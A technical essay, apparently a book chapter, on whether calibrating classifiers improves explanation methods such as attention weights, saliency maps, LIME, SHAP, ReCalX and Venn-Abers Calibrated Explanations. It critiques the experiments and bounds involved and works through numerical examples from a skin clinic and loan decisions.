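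If the attention weights matter, shuffling them among the films should change the prediction. Jain and Madhyastha shuffled them 100 times for each test case and found that the more confident the network was, the less its output changed. They concluded that attention is a less reliable explanation when a model is overconfident.

Saturation alone could produce this pattern. The same change in the logit moves a probability near 1 much less than it moves one near 0.5, so the weights could affect the logit just as much when the network is confident as when it is not.

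It is also unclear how overconfident the network was, because the researchers drew separate reliability diagrams for films that users had and hadn't interacted with. When one outcome is rare, even a calibrated model looks overconfident on the diagram for that outcome. Suppose a calibrated model is 80% confident of an interaction for 100 films and 80% confident of no interaction for another 1,000. Users interact with 80 of the first group and 200 of the second. Among those 280 films, the model was right about only 80, or 29%, despite being 80% confident in each prediction. Interactions were rarer still in the study's test data, at one in 100 cases.

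Jain and Madhyastha then retrained the network with extra weight on the rarer class, and shuffling affected the new network much more. They took this as a sign that its attention was more reliable. But they reported no calibration error for either network, and this kind of weighting can make calibration worse. The training data had four cases without an interaction for every case with one. If the training procedure counts each interaction four times, a network that fits the weighted data perfectly will predict 0.5 when the true probability is 0.2. Retraining also changes the network's internals, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of calibration.

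### Saliency maps before and after recalibration

Post-hoc recalibration allows a cleaner comparison because it leaves the network unchanged. Scafarto and colleagues applied temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration to five image classifiers, using photographs of everyday objects (CIFAR-100), dishes (Food-101) and birds. Dirichlet calibration multiplies the logarithms of the class probabilities by a matrix and adds a constant for each class. Both methods greatly reduced the ECE.

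| Network | Images | Accuracy | ECE before | After temperature scaling | After Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 68% | 0.200 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| ResNet32 | CIFAR-100 | 64% | 0.148 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| VGG16 | Food-101 | 45% | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.063 |
| ResNet50 | Food-101 | 82% | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.046 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Birds | 80% | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.009 |

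The researchers then produced saliency maps for 2,500 other images from each dataset with four methods. Plain gradients and integrated gradients use the network's internals, while RISE and Meaningful Perturbation use only its output. RISE hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and assigns more importance to the pixels that were visible when the score was high. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small, smooth mask that lowers the score of the predicted class as much as possible.

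Scafarto and colleagues measured faithfulness with a deletion test. They blurred the pixels of each picture in order, starting with those the map ranked highest, and recorded the probability of the predicted class. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the probability curve. Because recalibrated models start out less confident, they divided each curve by its starting value.

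They also compared each map with a random baseline, which they made by dividing the picture into 100 patches, removing them in random order, and averaging the results over five orders. For all but one combination of model and method, calibration increased the share of maps that beat this baseline. Meaningful Perturbation had the best deletion scores before calibration and improved the most. RISE was second best and also improved, while the gradient methods changed little.

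The researchers also tried a range of temperatures for two networks on CIFAR-100. Meaningful Perturbation had its best deletion scores at about the temperature that calibrated the network, and its scores were worse at higher and lower temperatures. This is the strongest evidence in the study that calibration itself matters. If the benefit came only from lower confidence, raising the temperature further should have improved the scores.

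Dirichlet calibration improved the deletion scores more than temperature scaling did, even though the two methods left similar calibration errors in most cases. Scafarto and colleagues say the difference arises because Dirichlet calibration can change the predicted class. If so, some of the maps explain a different prediction from the one the uncalibrated model made, and we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better probabilities.

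The choice of methods also limits the conclusion. The researchers dropped Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation because early tests showed little effect. They didn't evaluate LIME or SHAP, which they considered computationally demanding and not well suited to images. Their advice to calibrate models before interpreting them therefore rests mainly on Meaningful Perturbation and RISE.

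### Problems with the deletion test

Recalibration changes the probability that the deletion test measures, so a map's score can change even if the map doesn't. Suppose that blurring a picture in four equal steps lowers a two-class model's logit from 6 to 5, 4, 3 and 2. The area under the normalised probability curve is 0.97. After temperature scaling with T = 4, the same map scores 0.89 on the same picture, which looks like an improvement because lower scores are better on this test.

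Recalibration can also make the score worse. If blurring another picture lowers the logit from 6 to 0, −4, −6 and −6, recalibration raises the area from 0.26 to 0.44. In these examples, recalibration improves the score of a poor map and worsens that of a good one. This effect can't easily explain why Meaningful Perturbation, the best method before recalibration, improved the most.

Scafarto and colleagues checked for such a bias and found that random maps gave similar curves before and after calibration. This is reassuring, but only for curves like those that random maps produce. A better check would be to score both the old and new maps on the original model, then score both on the recalibrated one. If the new map scored higher on both models, it would be hard to dismiss the gain as a product of the test.

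The comparison with random maps also has a weakness, because the random baseline removed whole patches while the maps ranked individual pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that perturbation tests are sensitive to the size of the pieces removed, to what replaces them, and to whether the score is for the predicted or the correct class. A gradient map often scatters its highest-ranked pixels across the picture, and blurring a few isolated pixels may leave an object recognisable. Scafarto and colleagues acknowledge that deletion seems to favour maps that highlight regions over those that highlight fine detail. This could explain part of the gap between the perturbation methods and the gradient methods.

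One alternative is to remove the highest-ranked features from all the data, retrain the model, and see how much accuracy it loses. Scafarto and colleagues thought this took too much computation. *EvalAttAI* (2023) also points out that retraining changes the model's parameters, so the test no longer evaluates the explanation on the model it was supposed to explain. A feature could be important to the original model, and removing it could still make no difference to accuracy after retraining, because the new model learned to use another feature instead. At the skin clinic, a model that had relied on rulers could learn to use asymmetry once the rulers were gone and be just as accurate as before.

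### Calibration or a better setting?

Meaningful Perturbation balances the model's score against two penalties. It chooses the mask that minimises

λ × (area hidden) + β × (roughness of the mask) + (probability of the class in the masked picture).

Recalibration changes only the last term, but it can have much the same effect as choosing different values for λ and β. Suppose hiding a patch adds 0.05 to the penalties and lowers the logit from 5 to 3. In the original model, the probability falls by 0.04, so the method leaves the patch visible. After temperature scaling with T = 4, the probability falls by 0.10, so the method hides the patch. The method would also have hidden the patch without recalibration if the added penalty had been 0.03.

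Temperature scaling isn't exactly equivalent to changing the penalties, because it makes the score more sensitive where the model was very confident and less sensitive near a probability of 0.5, and no single change to the penalties can do both. But the original networks were overconfident, so the search often started where the probability hardly responded to the mask. There, the penalties have too much influence, and the probability does little to guide the search towards the features that matter.

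Scafarto and colleagues did not tune the search settings for each model. They note that Meaningful Perturbation is prone to visual artefacts unless someone tunes it carefully, and they recommend calibration when tuning isn't feasible. This advice is useful because fitting one temperature takes much less work than trying many combinations of λ and β. But it doesn't show whether a calibrated probability is better for this purpose than any other score on a convenient scale.

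Two further experiments could help settle this. One would tune λ and β separately for the original and recalibrated models and check whether any difference remained. The other would repeat the temperature series with different penalties. If the best temperature always matched the one that calibrates the network, calibration would be the likely cause. If the best temperature changed with the penalties, the original result would probably be a coincidence of the chosen settings.

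### Smooth and stable maps

Scafarto and colleagues also describe the maps of calibrated models as easier for people to read, although no people took part in the study. They split each map into highlighted and background areas and measured the total variation, which is higher when the boundary between the areas is longer and more broken up. Calibration reduced total variation for both perturbation methods, by a factor of about ten for Meaningful Perturbation, and did not increase it for the others.

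To test stability, the researchers made 40 slightly noisy copies of each of 150 CIFAR-100 images and measured how much the maps changed relative to the noise. Meaningful Perturbation became considerably more stable after calibration, while the other methods did not. RISE remained the least stable. The researchers attribute this to its random masks and think that using more masks would help.

A map can be smooth and stable without being faithful. A method that highlights the same disc in the centre of every picture would produce perfectly smooth maps that noise never changes. Its maps might beat random ones in a deletion test, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Yet they would be identical for every model, including one with random weights. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes a check by Adebayo and colleagues that exposes this kind of failure. They found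 that some saliency maps hardly depended on the model's parameters.

Smoothing a map can also make it less accurate. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, produces much clearer maps than plain gradients. But according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), its maps describe the model's behaviour at the image itself slightly less precisely. *What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks* (2024) reports that more faithful attributions are usually harder to interpret; at the extreme, the entire network is a fully faithful explanation, but nobody can read it.

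In Scafarto's experiment, the maps from Meaningful Perturbation became smoother and their deletion scores improved, so the added smoothness did not obviously reduce faithfulness. But the gains in smoothness, stability and deletion scores could all have the same cause. Stronger guidance from the model's score would make the search less likely to leave stray marks, which would improve all three. We therefore can't treat them as independent evidence that calibration helps.

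### When the explanation implies a probability

*Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) argues for a different standard, in which a good explanation's feature weights must match the model's probability and that probability must match reality. By this standard, an explanation of a badly calibrated model is of questionable value for decisions even if it describes the model accurately.

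The same group tested how calibration affects LIME's explanations, using 25 datasets with two possible outcomes. They used Platt scaling and Venn-Abers prediction to recalibrate random forests and XGBoost models, both of which combine many decision trees. They found that explanations of better-calibrated models were also better calibrated.

A LIME explanation can have a calibration error because its linear model also produces a probability. Adding the linear model's constant to the feature contributions gives an estimate for each case, and these estimates can be compared with the observed outcomes. The researchers calculated the ECE and the log loss, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. After recalibration, both figures for the explanations came closer to those for the models being explained.

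For example, suppose a bank's model gives each of 100 applicants a 0.90 chance of repaying, but only 75 of them repay. For each applicant, LIME gives a constant of 0.60 and contributions of 0.20 for income and 0.10 for savings. These add up to 0.90, so the explanation overstates the repayment rate by 0.15, as the model does. If recalibration reduces the model's probability to 0.75 and the contributions to 0.10 and 0.05, the explanation's calibration error falls to zero, but income still counts for twice as much as savings.

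The smaller contributions help someone who wants to know how far these facts move the estimated chance of repayment. But the test checks only the total, not how LIME divides it among the features. At the skin clinic, a correct explanation of the model that uses asymmetry would start at 0.5 and add 0.3 for an asymmetric lesion or subtract 0.3 for a symmetric one. Replacing "asymmetry" with "ruler" in every explanation would leave the totals unchanged and the calibration error at zero, but every explanation would give the wrong reason.

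LIME can make mistakes of this kind. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) tested it on artificial data in which a known decision tree determined which features mattered in each region. The models were again a random forest and a set of boosted trees. LIME found the three features that mattered across the whole dataset but missed those that mattered only in particular regions. For one case, it found the local features when it sampled altered copies much closer to the original. Calibration wouldn't have corrected this, because the problem was which copies LIME sampled.

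Recalibration can also fail to improve the probabilities. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tried Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn-Abers prediction on a random forest that predicted loan outcomes. Most of these methods slightly worsened the model's accuracy and calibration measures, so the study kept the original model. Anyone who recalibrates a model should check that its calibration error has fallen before expecting better explanations.

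### Later experiments

Later studies have not directly replicated these results. In 2025, Decker and colleagues still described them as first evidence that basic calibration might help explanations. Their main experiments compare uncalibrated models with models recalibrated on the altered inputs that explanation methods create. They report more faithful and more stable explanations from the recalibrated models, but Scafarto and colleagues tested a different treatment.

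*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) finds that calibrated models lead to better explanations, but it uses "calibrated" in another sense. Its method adjusts the logits for an incomplete input so that the prediction matches the model's prediction for the complete one. If the model misclassifies a complete brain scan, the method adjusts the prediction for a partial scan to match that wrong answer. This may be appropriate for explaining the model, but it doesn't make the predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur.

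On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations scored better on sufficiency after this adjustment. Sufficiency tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough on their own to preserve the model's original confidence. But the adjustment trains the model to preserve its predictions when features are missing, so the scores would probably improve somewhat even if the rankings stayed the same. As with the deletion test, one would have to score the rankings from before and after the adjustment on the same model to tell whether the rankings had improved.

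### Calibration during training

Some training techniques also affect calibration. Label smoothing gives the correct class a target slightly below 1, such as 0.9, and divides the rest among the other classes, which discourages extreme confidence. Mixup trains the network on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Scafarto and colleagues mention earlier evidence that mixup greatly affects calibration, but leave its effect on explanations to future research.

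Unlike temperature scaling, these techniques change what the network learns. A network trained with mixup might rely on different parts of a picture, so its saliency maps could change for reasons unrelated to its probabilities. Other training methods can have mixed effects on the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), training on images altered to fool the network made the maps more concentrated but sometimes less stable. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training restored the stability and largely kept the other benefits. The study didn't examine calibration.

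An experiment on label smoothing would also have to account for random differences between training runs. Jain and Madhyastha trained their recommender ten times, changing only the random seed, and compared the 10% of films that received the most attention in each run. For confident recommendations, two runs typically shared only about two thirds of these films, although the quality of the recommendations barely varied. Researchers who compared one ordinary network with one trained using label smoothing could easily mistake such differences for an effect of calibration.

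Researchers could instead train several networks of each kind and compare their explanations before and after temperature scaling. If explanations still differed more between the two kinds than within each kind once calibration errors were equal, the cause would probably be what the networks had learned from label smoothing. If the difference between the kinds disappeared, the probabilities would be the more likely cause.

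## Why is calibration on ordinary inputs not enough for perturbation-based explanations?

A model can be perfectly calibrated on ordinary inputs and badly calibrated on the altered ones that LIME, SHAP and similar methods use to explain it. These methods blank out some features, blur them or replace them with an average, and a calibration test on ordinary data doesn't cover the resulting inputs.

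This can happen even at the skin clinic, with a model that uses both features correctly. The model gives a 0.94 probability of malignancy to an asymmetric lesion photographed with a ruler, 0.5 to a lesion with only one of the two features, and 0.06 to a lesion with neither. It is calibrated on the clinic's photos. To find out what asymmetry alone contributes, an explanation method erases the rulers. The model then gives 0.5 to asymmetric lesions, 80% of which are malignant, and 0.06 to symmetric ones, 20% of which are malignant. The model learned that lesions photographed without a ruler are mostly benign, but that no longer holds once the method has erased the rulers.

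Unlike those edited photos, which look normal, many altered inputs look like nothing in the training data. Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan in which a network correctly detects a tumour. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes an extreme case. Suppose researchers train a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, and then explain each prediction by comparing the model's output for the word with its output for a special mask symbol. The mask never appears in the training data for this task, so the model can't have learned from that data how to classify it. Its output for the mask is arbitrary, because it depends largely on the model's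 random starting values and on settings the researchers chose before training.

### How calibration error distorts a feature's score

Decker and colleagues worked out how such errors affect the predictive power of a set of features S. Predictive power is the amount by which a model's average loss falls when the features in S are visible, compared with when every feature is hidden. The loss is the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If f_S is the model's output when only S is visible, and f_∅ its output when nothing is, then

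predictive power of S = KL(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S, Y) − CE(f_S).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), is the extra loss from predicting probabilities q when the true frequencies are p. It is zero only when the two match.

The first term, the baseline bias, compares the overall frequencies of the outcomes, P_Y, with the model's output when every feature is hidden. It is zero when that output equals P_Y.

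The second term is the mutual information between the output and the outcome, or how much the output reduces uncertainty about what will happen. It depends on how well the output separates the cases, so it would be the same if the model gave 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.8 and 0.2.

The third term is the calibration error when only S is visible. Unlike ECE, it averages the KL divergence between the observed frequencies and the stated probabilities, so it has the same unit as the loss (nats, if the logarithms are natural).

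Suppose the two outcomes are equally common, and the model gives 0.5 when it sees nothing. The baseline bias is then zero. Showing the model one feature makes it right 80% of the time, but it gives its answers 99% confidence. The other two terms are

I = ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.19

CE = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) = 0.43.

The feature's predictive power is 0.19 − 0.43 = −0.24, so it appears to be harmful. The average loss does rise, from 0.69 to 0.93, because the confident mistakes add more loss than the extra correct answers remove. A second feature that makes the model right only 60% of the time, with 60% confidence, scores 0.02 and ranks higher. Temperature scaling with T = 3.3 would reduce the model's confidence with the first feature from 99% to 80% and raise that feature's score to 0.19, putting the two in the right order.

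Baseline bias can be large too. At the skin clinic, hiding both features leaves what looks like a symmetric lesion without a ruler, so the model predicts a 0.06 probability of malignancy for every lesion, when half are malignant. The bias is 0.75 nats, about four times the information in asymmetry. But it adds the same amount to the value of every set with at least one visible feature. A Shapley calculation divides that amount equally among the features, so their order doesn't change. Calibration error can change the order because it differs between sets.

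The formula assumes that hiding every feature produces the same input for every case. This is true when a fixed value replaces each feature, but blurred photos still differ from one another and may contain information about the outcome. One would have to subtract that information.

If the model is calibrated under every perturbation, the first and third terms are zero and the predictive power equals the mutual information. Decker and colleagues conclude that recalibrating on ordinary inputs, as Scafarto and colleagues did, isn't enough.

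### A temperature for each level of perturbation

Their own method, ReCalX, fits several temperatures instead of one. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, an earlier and shorter paper, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the perturbation level, which is the fraction of features hidden, into ten equal ranges.
2. Take 200 held-out cases with known outcomes. For each range, make ten copies of every case and hide a random selection of features in each copy, so that the fraction hidden falls within the range.
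3. For each range, find the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on those 2,000 copies.
4. When explaining a prediction, check what fraction of the features each query hides, and divide the logits by the temperature for that range.

LIME or SHAP then runs as usual on the recalibrated probabilities. The extra step doesn't change the predicted classes and typically takes milliseconds. A few hundred held-out cases are enough to get most of the possible improvement, and using more than ten ranges adds little.

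The researchers tested ReCalX on four image classifiers with ImageNet photos, and on two kinds of network with four tabular datasets. They hid parts of photos by setting pixels to zero or blurring them, and hid tabular features by replacing them with their averages. The table shows the largest calibration error at any perturbation level for some of these tests.

| Model | Data | How features were hidden | Before | One temperature | ReCalX |
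|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | photographs | zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | photographs | zeros | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | photographs | zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| ViT | photographs | blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| Simple network | credit | averages | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
| Tabular ResNet | credit | averages | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |
| Tabular ResNet | "Pol" | averages | 0.863 | 1.017 | 0.091 |

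Before recalibration, ResNet50's error is about as large as in the example above, where the model was 99% confident but right 80% of the time.

Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on unaltered inputs, increased the largest error in 9 of the 16 combinations of model, data and perturbation, including 7 of the 8 tabular ones. This is probably because some of these models were slightly underconfident on unaltered inputs. The fitted temperature would then be below 1, making every prediction more confident, including already overconfident predictions on altered inputs.

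ReCalX reduced the largest error in all 16 combinations, though by only 7% for the tabular ResNet on the credit data. No single temperature could do the same, because the error depends on how much of the input is hidden. For most models, the error grew as more features were hidden, but for ResNet50 it was largest when few were hidden.

ReCalX may also change the order of Shapley values on the logit scale, because each explanation combines queries with different temperatures. Ordinary temperature scaling leaves that order unchanged. In the earlier loan example, savings led income by 0.5. With a temperature of 4 when one feature is hidden and 1 when two are hidden, income would lead by 0.25.

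### Errors that a temperature can't correct

Temperatures adjust how extreme the probabilities are, but not which class they favour. At the skin clinic, the model gives 0.5 to asymmetric lesions once the rulers are gone. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, which stays 0 when divided by any temperature, so ReCalX can't bring the prediction closer to the true rate of 80%. Adding 1.39 to every logit would correct both groups, changing 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.06 to 0.2. Platt scaling can make this correction because it also adds a constant to the logit.

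Sridhar and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that ReCalX corrects confidence and their own method corrects a systematic skew towards one class. Their method uses matrix scaling, which can change which class the model predicts, and it worked better when fitted separately for each fraction of hidden features. Ordinary temperature scaling did little to reduce the skew in their experiments, but they measured skew by how often the model predicted each class. Temperature scaling can't change that, so the comparison was bound to favour their method.

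One alternative is to make the altered inputs more realistic. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses an image-completion model to fill in the hidden parts of a picture. The filled-in pictures looked more realistic than LIME's altered copies, and the explanations scored better on a saliency measure, but the method takes more computation than LIME. Realistic pictures also don't guarantee calibrated predictions. Even a perfect edit that replaced each ruler with skin would produce the kind of photo that the clinic's model misjudges.

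Hase and colleagues instead train the model on altered inputs. For each training text, they add a copy with most of its words hidden and the original label kept. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, and the models became much more robust to hidden words. But this produces a different model, so it can't help explain a prediction that an existing model has already made.

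They accept that when a particular model's confidence drops after someone hides a word, hiding the word caused the drop, however strange the new input is. Their own objection to unfamiliar inputs is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, while its response to a strange input may reflect its random starting values. ReCalX can make such a response less confident, but can't replace it with something the model has learned.

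### Do the explanations improve?

Decker and colleagues used a remove-and-retrain test on tabular data to check whether ReCalX identifies important features better. They computed Shapley values for 1,000 cases and averaged them to rank the features for the whole dataset. Then they removed the features in that order, retrained the model after each removal, and recorded how much its loss increased. They repeated the retraining with three random seeds.

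On the electricity data, removing the three features that ranked highest with ReCalX increased the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the three that ranked highest without it. Removing the features ranked highest with ReCalX also increased the loss more on other datasets, wherever the two rankings differed.

These results are good evidence that ReCalX finds features that are informative about the outcome. They are weaker evidence of which features the original model used, since a retrained model can use another feature in place of a missing one, as in the earlier example of the rulers. The test also matches ReCalX's aim of bringing a feature's score closer to its information about the outcome. As Hase and colleagues point out, tests of this kind evaluate a large set of explanations together and can't show whether the explanation of a single prediction is right.

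In a second experiment, the researchers measured stability by making tiny changes to 200 photographs and recording how much the explanations changed. Average sensitivity to these changes fell in all 24 combinations of four image classifiers, three explanation methods and two ways of hiding pixels. For ViT, it fell from 1.50 to 1.16 with LIME and pixels set to zero, but only from 1.63 to 1.57 with an approximate version of SHAP and blurring.

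This consistency suggests that miscalibration is one cause of unstable explanations. But a stable explanation can still be unfaithful. Higher temperatures also often shrink differences in probability, and therefore the attributions, so a fair comparison has to account for the size of the attributions.

The earlier paper by Decker and colleagues compared explanations with people's markings of the parts of photographs that mattered for recognising the object. With ReCalX, the rank correlation between these markings and the Shapley values rose from 0.164 to 0.240 for DenseNet and from 0.126 to 0.172 for ViT. The share of positive importance that fell inside a box around the object also rose, but only from 36.2% to 38.2% for DenseNet.

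Both measures test whether an explanation is plausible. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water, and it would score worse than a map that wrongly highlighted the boat. The higher scores are therefore encouraging only if the networks relied on the objects.

### Does the theory cover single predictions?

Predictive power is an average over a whole dataset, but people usually want an explanation of one prediction. For this case, Decker and colleagues prove a bound. Let φ be the attributions that a method gives, φ* those it would give if the model were perfectly calibrated under every perturbation, and d the number of features. With probability at least 1 − δ,

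(1/d) Σᵢ (φᵢ − φᵢ*)² ≤ 2 CE_max + √(8 log(1/δ)),

where CE_max is the largest calibration error for any set of visible features.

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the last term alone is 4.9. A Shapley value for a probability is an average of differences between probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. Two such values differ by at most 2, so their squared difference, and therefore the left side, can't exceed 4, however poor the calibration. A bound of 4.9 is therefore uninformative. The last term falls below 4 only at confidence levels under about 86%. It also doesn't shrink as calibration improves, so the bound is still 4.9 for a perfectly calibrated model, where φ and φ* are identical.

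A similar bound on the average over all cases is more useful. For Shapley values, the average of the left side is at most 2 CE_max, because the squared difference between two probabilities is at most half their KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). Using the table's errors for ViT with pixels set to zero, ReCalX lowers this bound from 0.52 to 0.016. The typical difference per feature (the square root of these figures) is then at most 0.12 instead of 0.72. The table's errors are for whole perturbation levels, so the error for a particular set of features could be larger.

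Even 0.12 is a loose limit for a photograph divided into hundreds of regions, where most attributions are much smaller. It would be more informative for a loan model with five features. In either case, the limit applies to an average over many predictions, and the explanation of any single prediction could be much further off.

### True to the model or true to the data?

A small distance from φ* is only desirable if φ* is the right explanation, and whether it is depends on how one settles an older dispute about Shapley values. Calculating them requires deciding what the model's expected output is when some features are unknown. The interventional approach replaces the unknown features with values from other cases, regardless of how they relate to the known ones. The conditional approach uses only values consistent with the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature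 Attribution*, note that the two generally agree only when the features are independent.

At the clinic, half of all photos include a ruler, but 68% of photos of asymmetric lesions do. For an asymmetric lesion, the model that uses both features therefore has an expected output of 0.72 under the interventional approach and 0.8 under the conditional approach. The true malignancy rate for asymmetric lesions is also 0.8. The conditional approach always matches the true rate when a model gives the true conditional probabilities, so it needs no recalibration for such a model.

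However, the conditional approach can give credit to features that a model doesn't use. The clinic's other model, g, uses only the ruler. Learning that a lesion is asymmetric makes a ruler more likely and raises g's expected output from 0.5 to 0.61, so asymmetry gets credit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), using a model that predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to body mass index, which was not one of the model's inputs, because it is correlated with them. The conditional approach is also harder to use because it requires estimates of how the features depend on one another (*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, 2023).

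Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. A refused loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the explanation should be true to the model. They tested this on real loans by replacing each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, and the predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. But this result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model like theirs, the interventional Shapley value is exactly how much the log-odds change when a feature moves to its average.

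A biologist looking for genes that affect a cancer drug cares about the disease and uses any one model only as a tool, so the explanation should be true to the data. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a linear model that used as few genes as possible. Ranking genes by conditional values identified more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. The researchers got similar results from interventional values by training a model that spread its weight over correlated genes. That took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

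ReCalX mixes the two aims. It hides features regardless of how they are connected, as in the interventional approach, but sets its temperatures by comparing the outputs with real outcomes. This can make an explanation less true to the model.

Suppose a bank's model sees only the first letter of an applicant's surname, and predicts a 0.9 chance of repayment for some letters and 0.6 for others, although 80% of the applicants in both groups repay. Perfect calibration would change both predictions to 0.8, so an explanation would give the letter no importance. That explanation would be correct about repayment, but it would hide that the original model gives some applicants lower scores because of their names. ReCalX can't make the two predictions equal, but it could bring them closer.

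The opposite mistake is possible too, because ReCalX's temperature depends on how many features are hidden. Suppose an explanation of g hides features by making the lesion symmetric and removing the ruler. When nothing is hidden, g is calibrated and T is 1. When one feature is hidden, g is right 65% of the time on average, and T is about 2.2. When both are hidden, g gives every lesion 0.2 although half are malignant, so T becomes very large and pushes the output to 0.5.

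For an asymmetric lesion photographed without a ruler, g gives 0.2 before recalibration whichever features are visible, so both attributions are zero. With ReCalX, the output is 0.5 with both features hidden, 0.35 with either one visible, and 0.2 with both visible. Asymmetry and the missing ruler each get an attribution of −0.15, although g ignores asymmetry. Each region's share of this effect would be small in a photograph with hundreds of regions, but the effect could matter in a table with few features.

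Decker and colleagues anticipate the concern that recalibration might distort the behaviour they want to explain. They reply that ReCalX preserves the output's information about the outcome for every set of visible features. This is true in both examples, but it doesn't answer the concern, because the guarantee covers each set separately and attributions depend on the differences between sets. The surname letter contains no information about repayment before or after recalibration, but it still affects the applicant's score. When only asymmetry is visible, g's output contains no information about malignancy, but asymmetry still gets half the credit.

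ReCalX therefore suits the biologist's problem better than the loan applicant's. If a bank uses temperature scaling before applying its cut-off, it should explain a refusal using the same temperature for every query, even where another temperature would give better-calibrated probabilities.

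## Can an explanation carry its own calibrated uncertainty?

Most attributions are single numbers with no indication of how far to trust them. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a calibrated 0.65 chance of repaying, and an explanation attributes 0.15 of this to owning a home. Knowing that the 0.65 is calibrated doesn't tell us how reliable the 0.15 is. A range around the 0.15, such as 0.09 to 0.20, would show how uncertain the attribution is. The applicant might also want to know why the bank isn't surer either way, which requires explaining the uncertainty instead of the prediction. The reason might be that a good income and heavy debts point in opposite directions.

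Calibrated Explanations, a method Löfström and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives a calibrated prediction and a range for each attribution. Both come from Venn-Abers prediction.

### Venn-Abers prediction

Ordinary isotonic regression returns one probability and doesn't show how much held-out data supports it. Venn-Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice for each new case:

1. Add the new case to the held-out cases as if its outcome were 0, fit isotonic regression, and read off the new case's probability, p0.
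2. Change the outcome to 1, fit again, and read off p1.

Suppose nine held-out applicants have scores near the new applicant's. Six have lower scores, and four of those repaid. The other three have about the same score as the new applicant, and two of them repaid. These three and the new applicant form the upper group. If the new applicant counts as repaying, three of the four in that group repaid, so p1 is 0.75. If the new applicant counts as not repaying, the group's repayment rate is 0.50. This is below the lower group's rate of 0.67, so isotonic regression merges the two groups. Six of the ten applicants in the merged group repaid, so p0 is 0.60.

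When a user needs a single probability, the method combines the two:

p = p1 ÷ (1 − p0 + p1) = 0.75 ÷ 1.15 = 0.65.

The value 0.65 is slightly closer to 0.5 than the midpoint, 0.675. The formula balances two possible losses. If the applicant repays, the log loss for 0.65 is 0.14 higher than for 0.75, and if the applicant does not repay, it is 0.14 higher than for 0.60.

One of the two assumed outcomes must be right, and the probability computed with it is calibrated, but nobody knows beforehand which probability that is. The calibration guarantee requires the new case and the held-out cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

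The interval from p0 to p1 need not contain the true probability, although Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024) write in *Fast Calibrated Explanations* that it must. Suppose the skin clinic's model f, which uses only asymmetry, gave 0.8 to 100 held-out lesions, of which 80 were malignant. The interval for the next such lesion runs from 80/101 to 81/101, or 0.79 to 0.80. If there is no ruler in the photo, the true conditional probability is 0.5, which is outside the interval.

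The interval isn't a confidence interval for the group's average either. Another sample of 100 such lesions could easily include only 75 malignant ones, and the interval would then be 0.74 to 0.75. The interval's width depends mainly on how many held-out cases have similar scores, so a patient with an unusual combination of features can get a narrow interval if the resulting score is common.

### Weights, intervals and alternative rules

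To find a feature's weight, Calibrated Explanations changes that feature alone and runs Venn-Abers prediction on the altered case. For a feature with a few categories, such as an applicant's housing status, it tries every other category.

| Housing | p0 | p1 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| owns (actual) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| rents | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| lives with family | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

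The weight is the actual combined probability minus the average for the altered cases, 0.65 − 0.505, or about 0.15. Subtracting the altered cases' average p1 (0.56) and average p0 (0.45) from 0.65 gives the ends of the weight's interval, 0.09 and 0.20.

For a numerical feature such as income, a small decision tree chooses a threshold. The method then replaces the applicant's income with the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the incomes on the other side of the threshold and averages the results. The explanation states the condition and the weight, for example "income above £30,000: +0.08".

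The altered cases also provide alternative rules, such as "if the applicant rented, the probability would be 0.40 to 0.52". Löfström and colleagues call these rules counterfactuals, although the change a rule describes may not alter the decision or be the smallest change that would.

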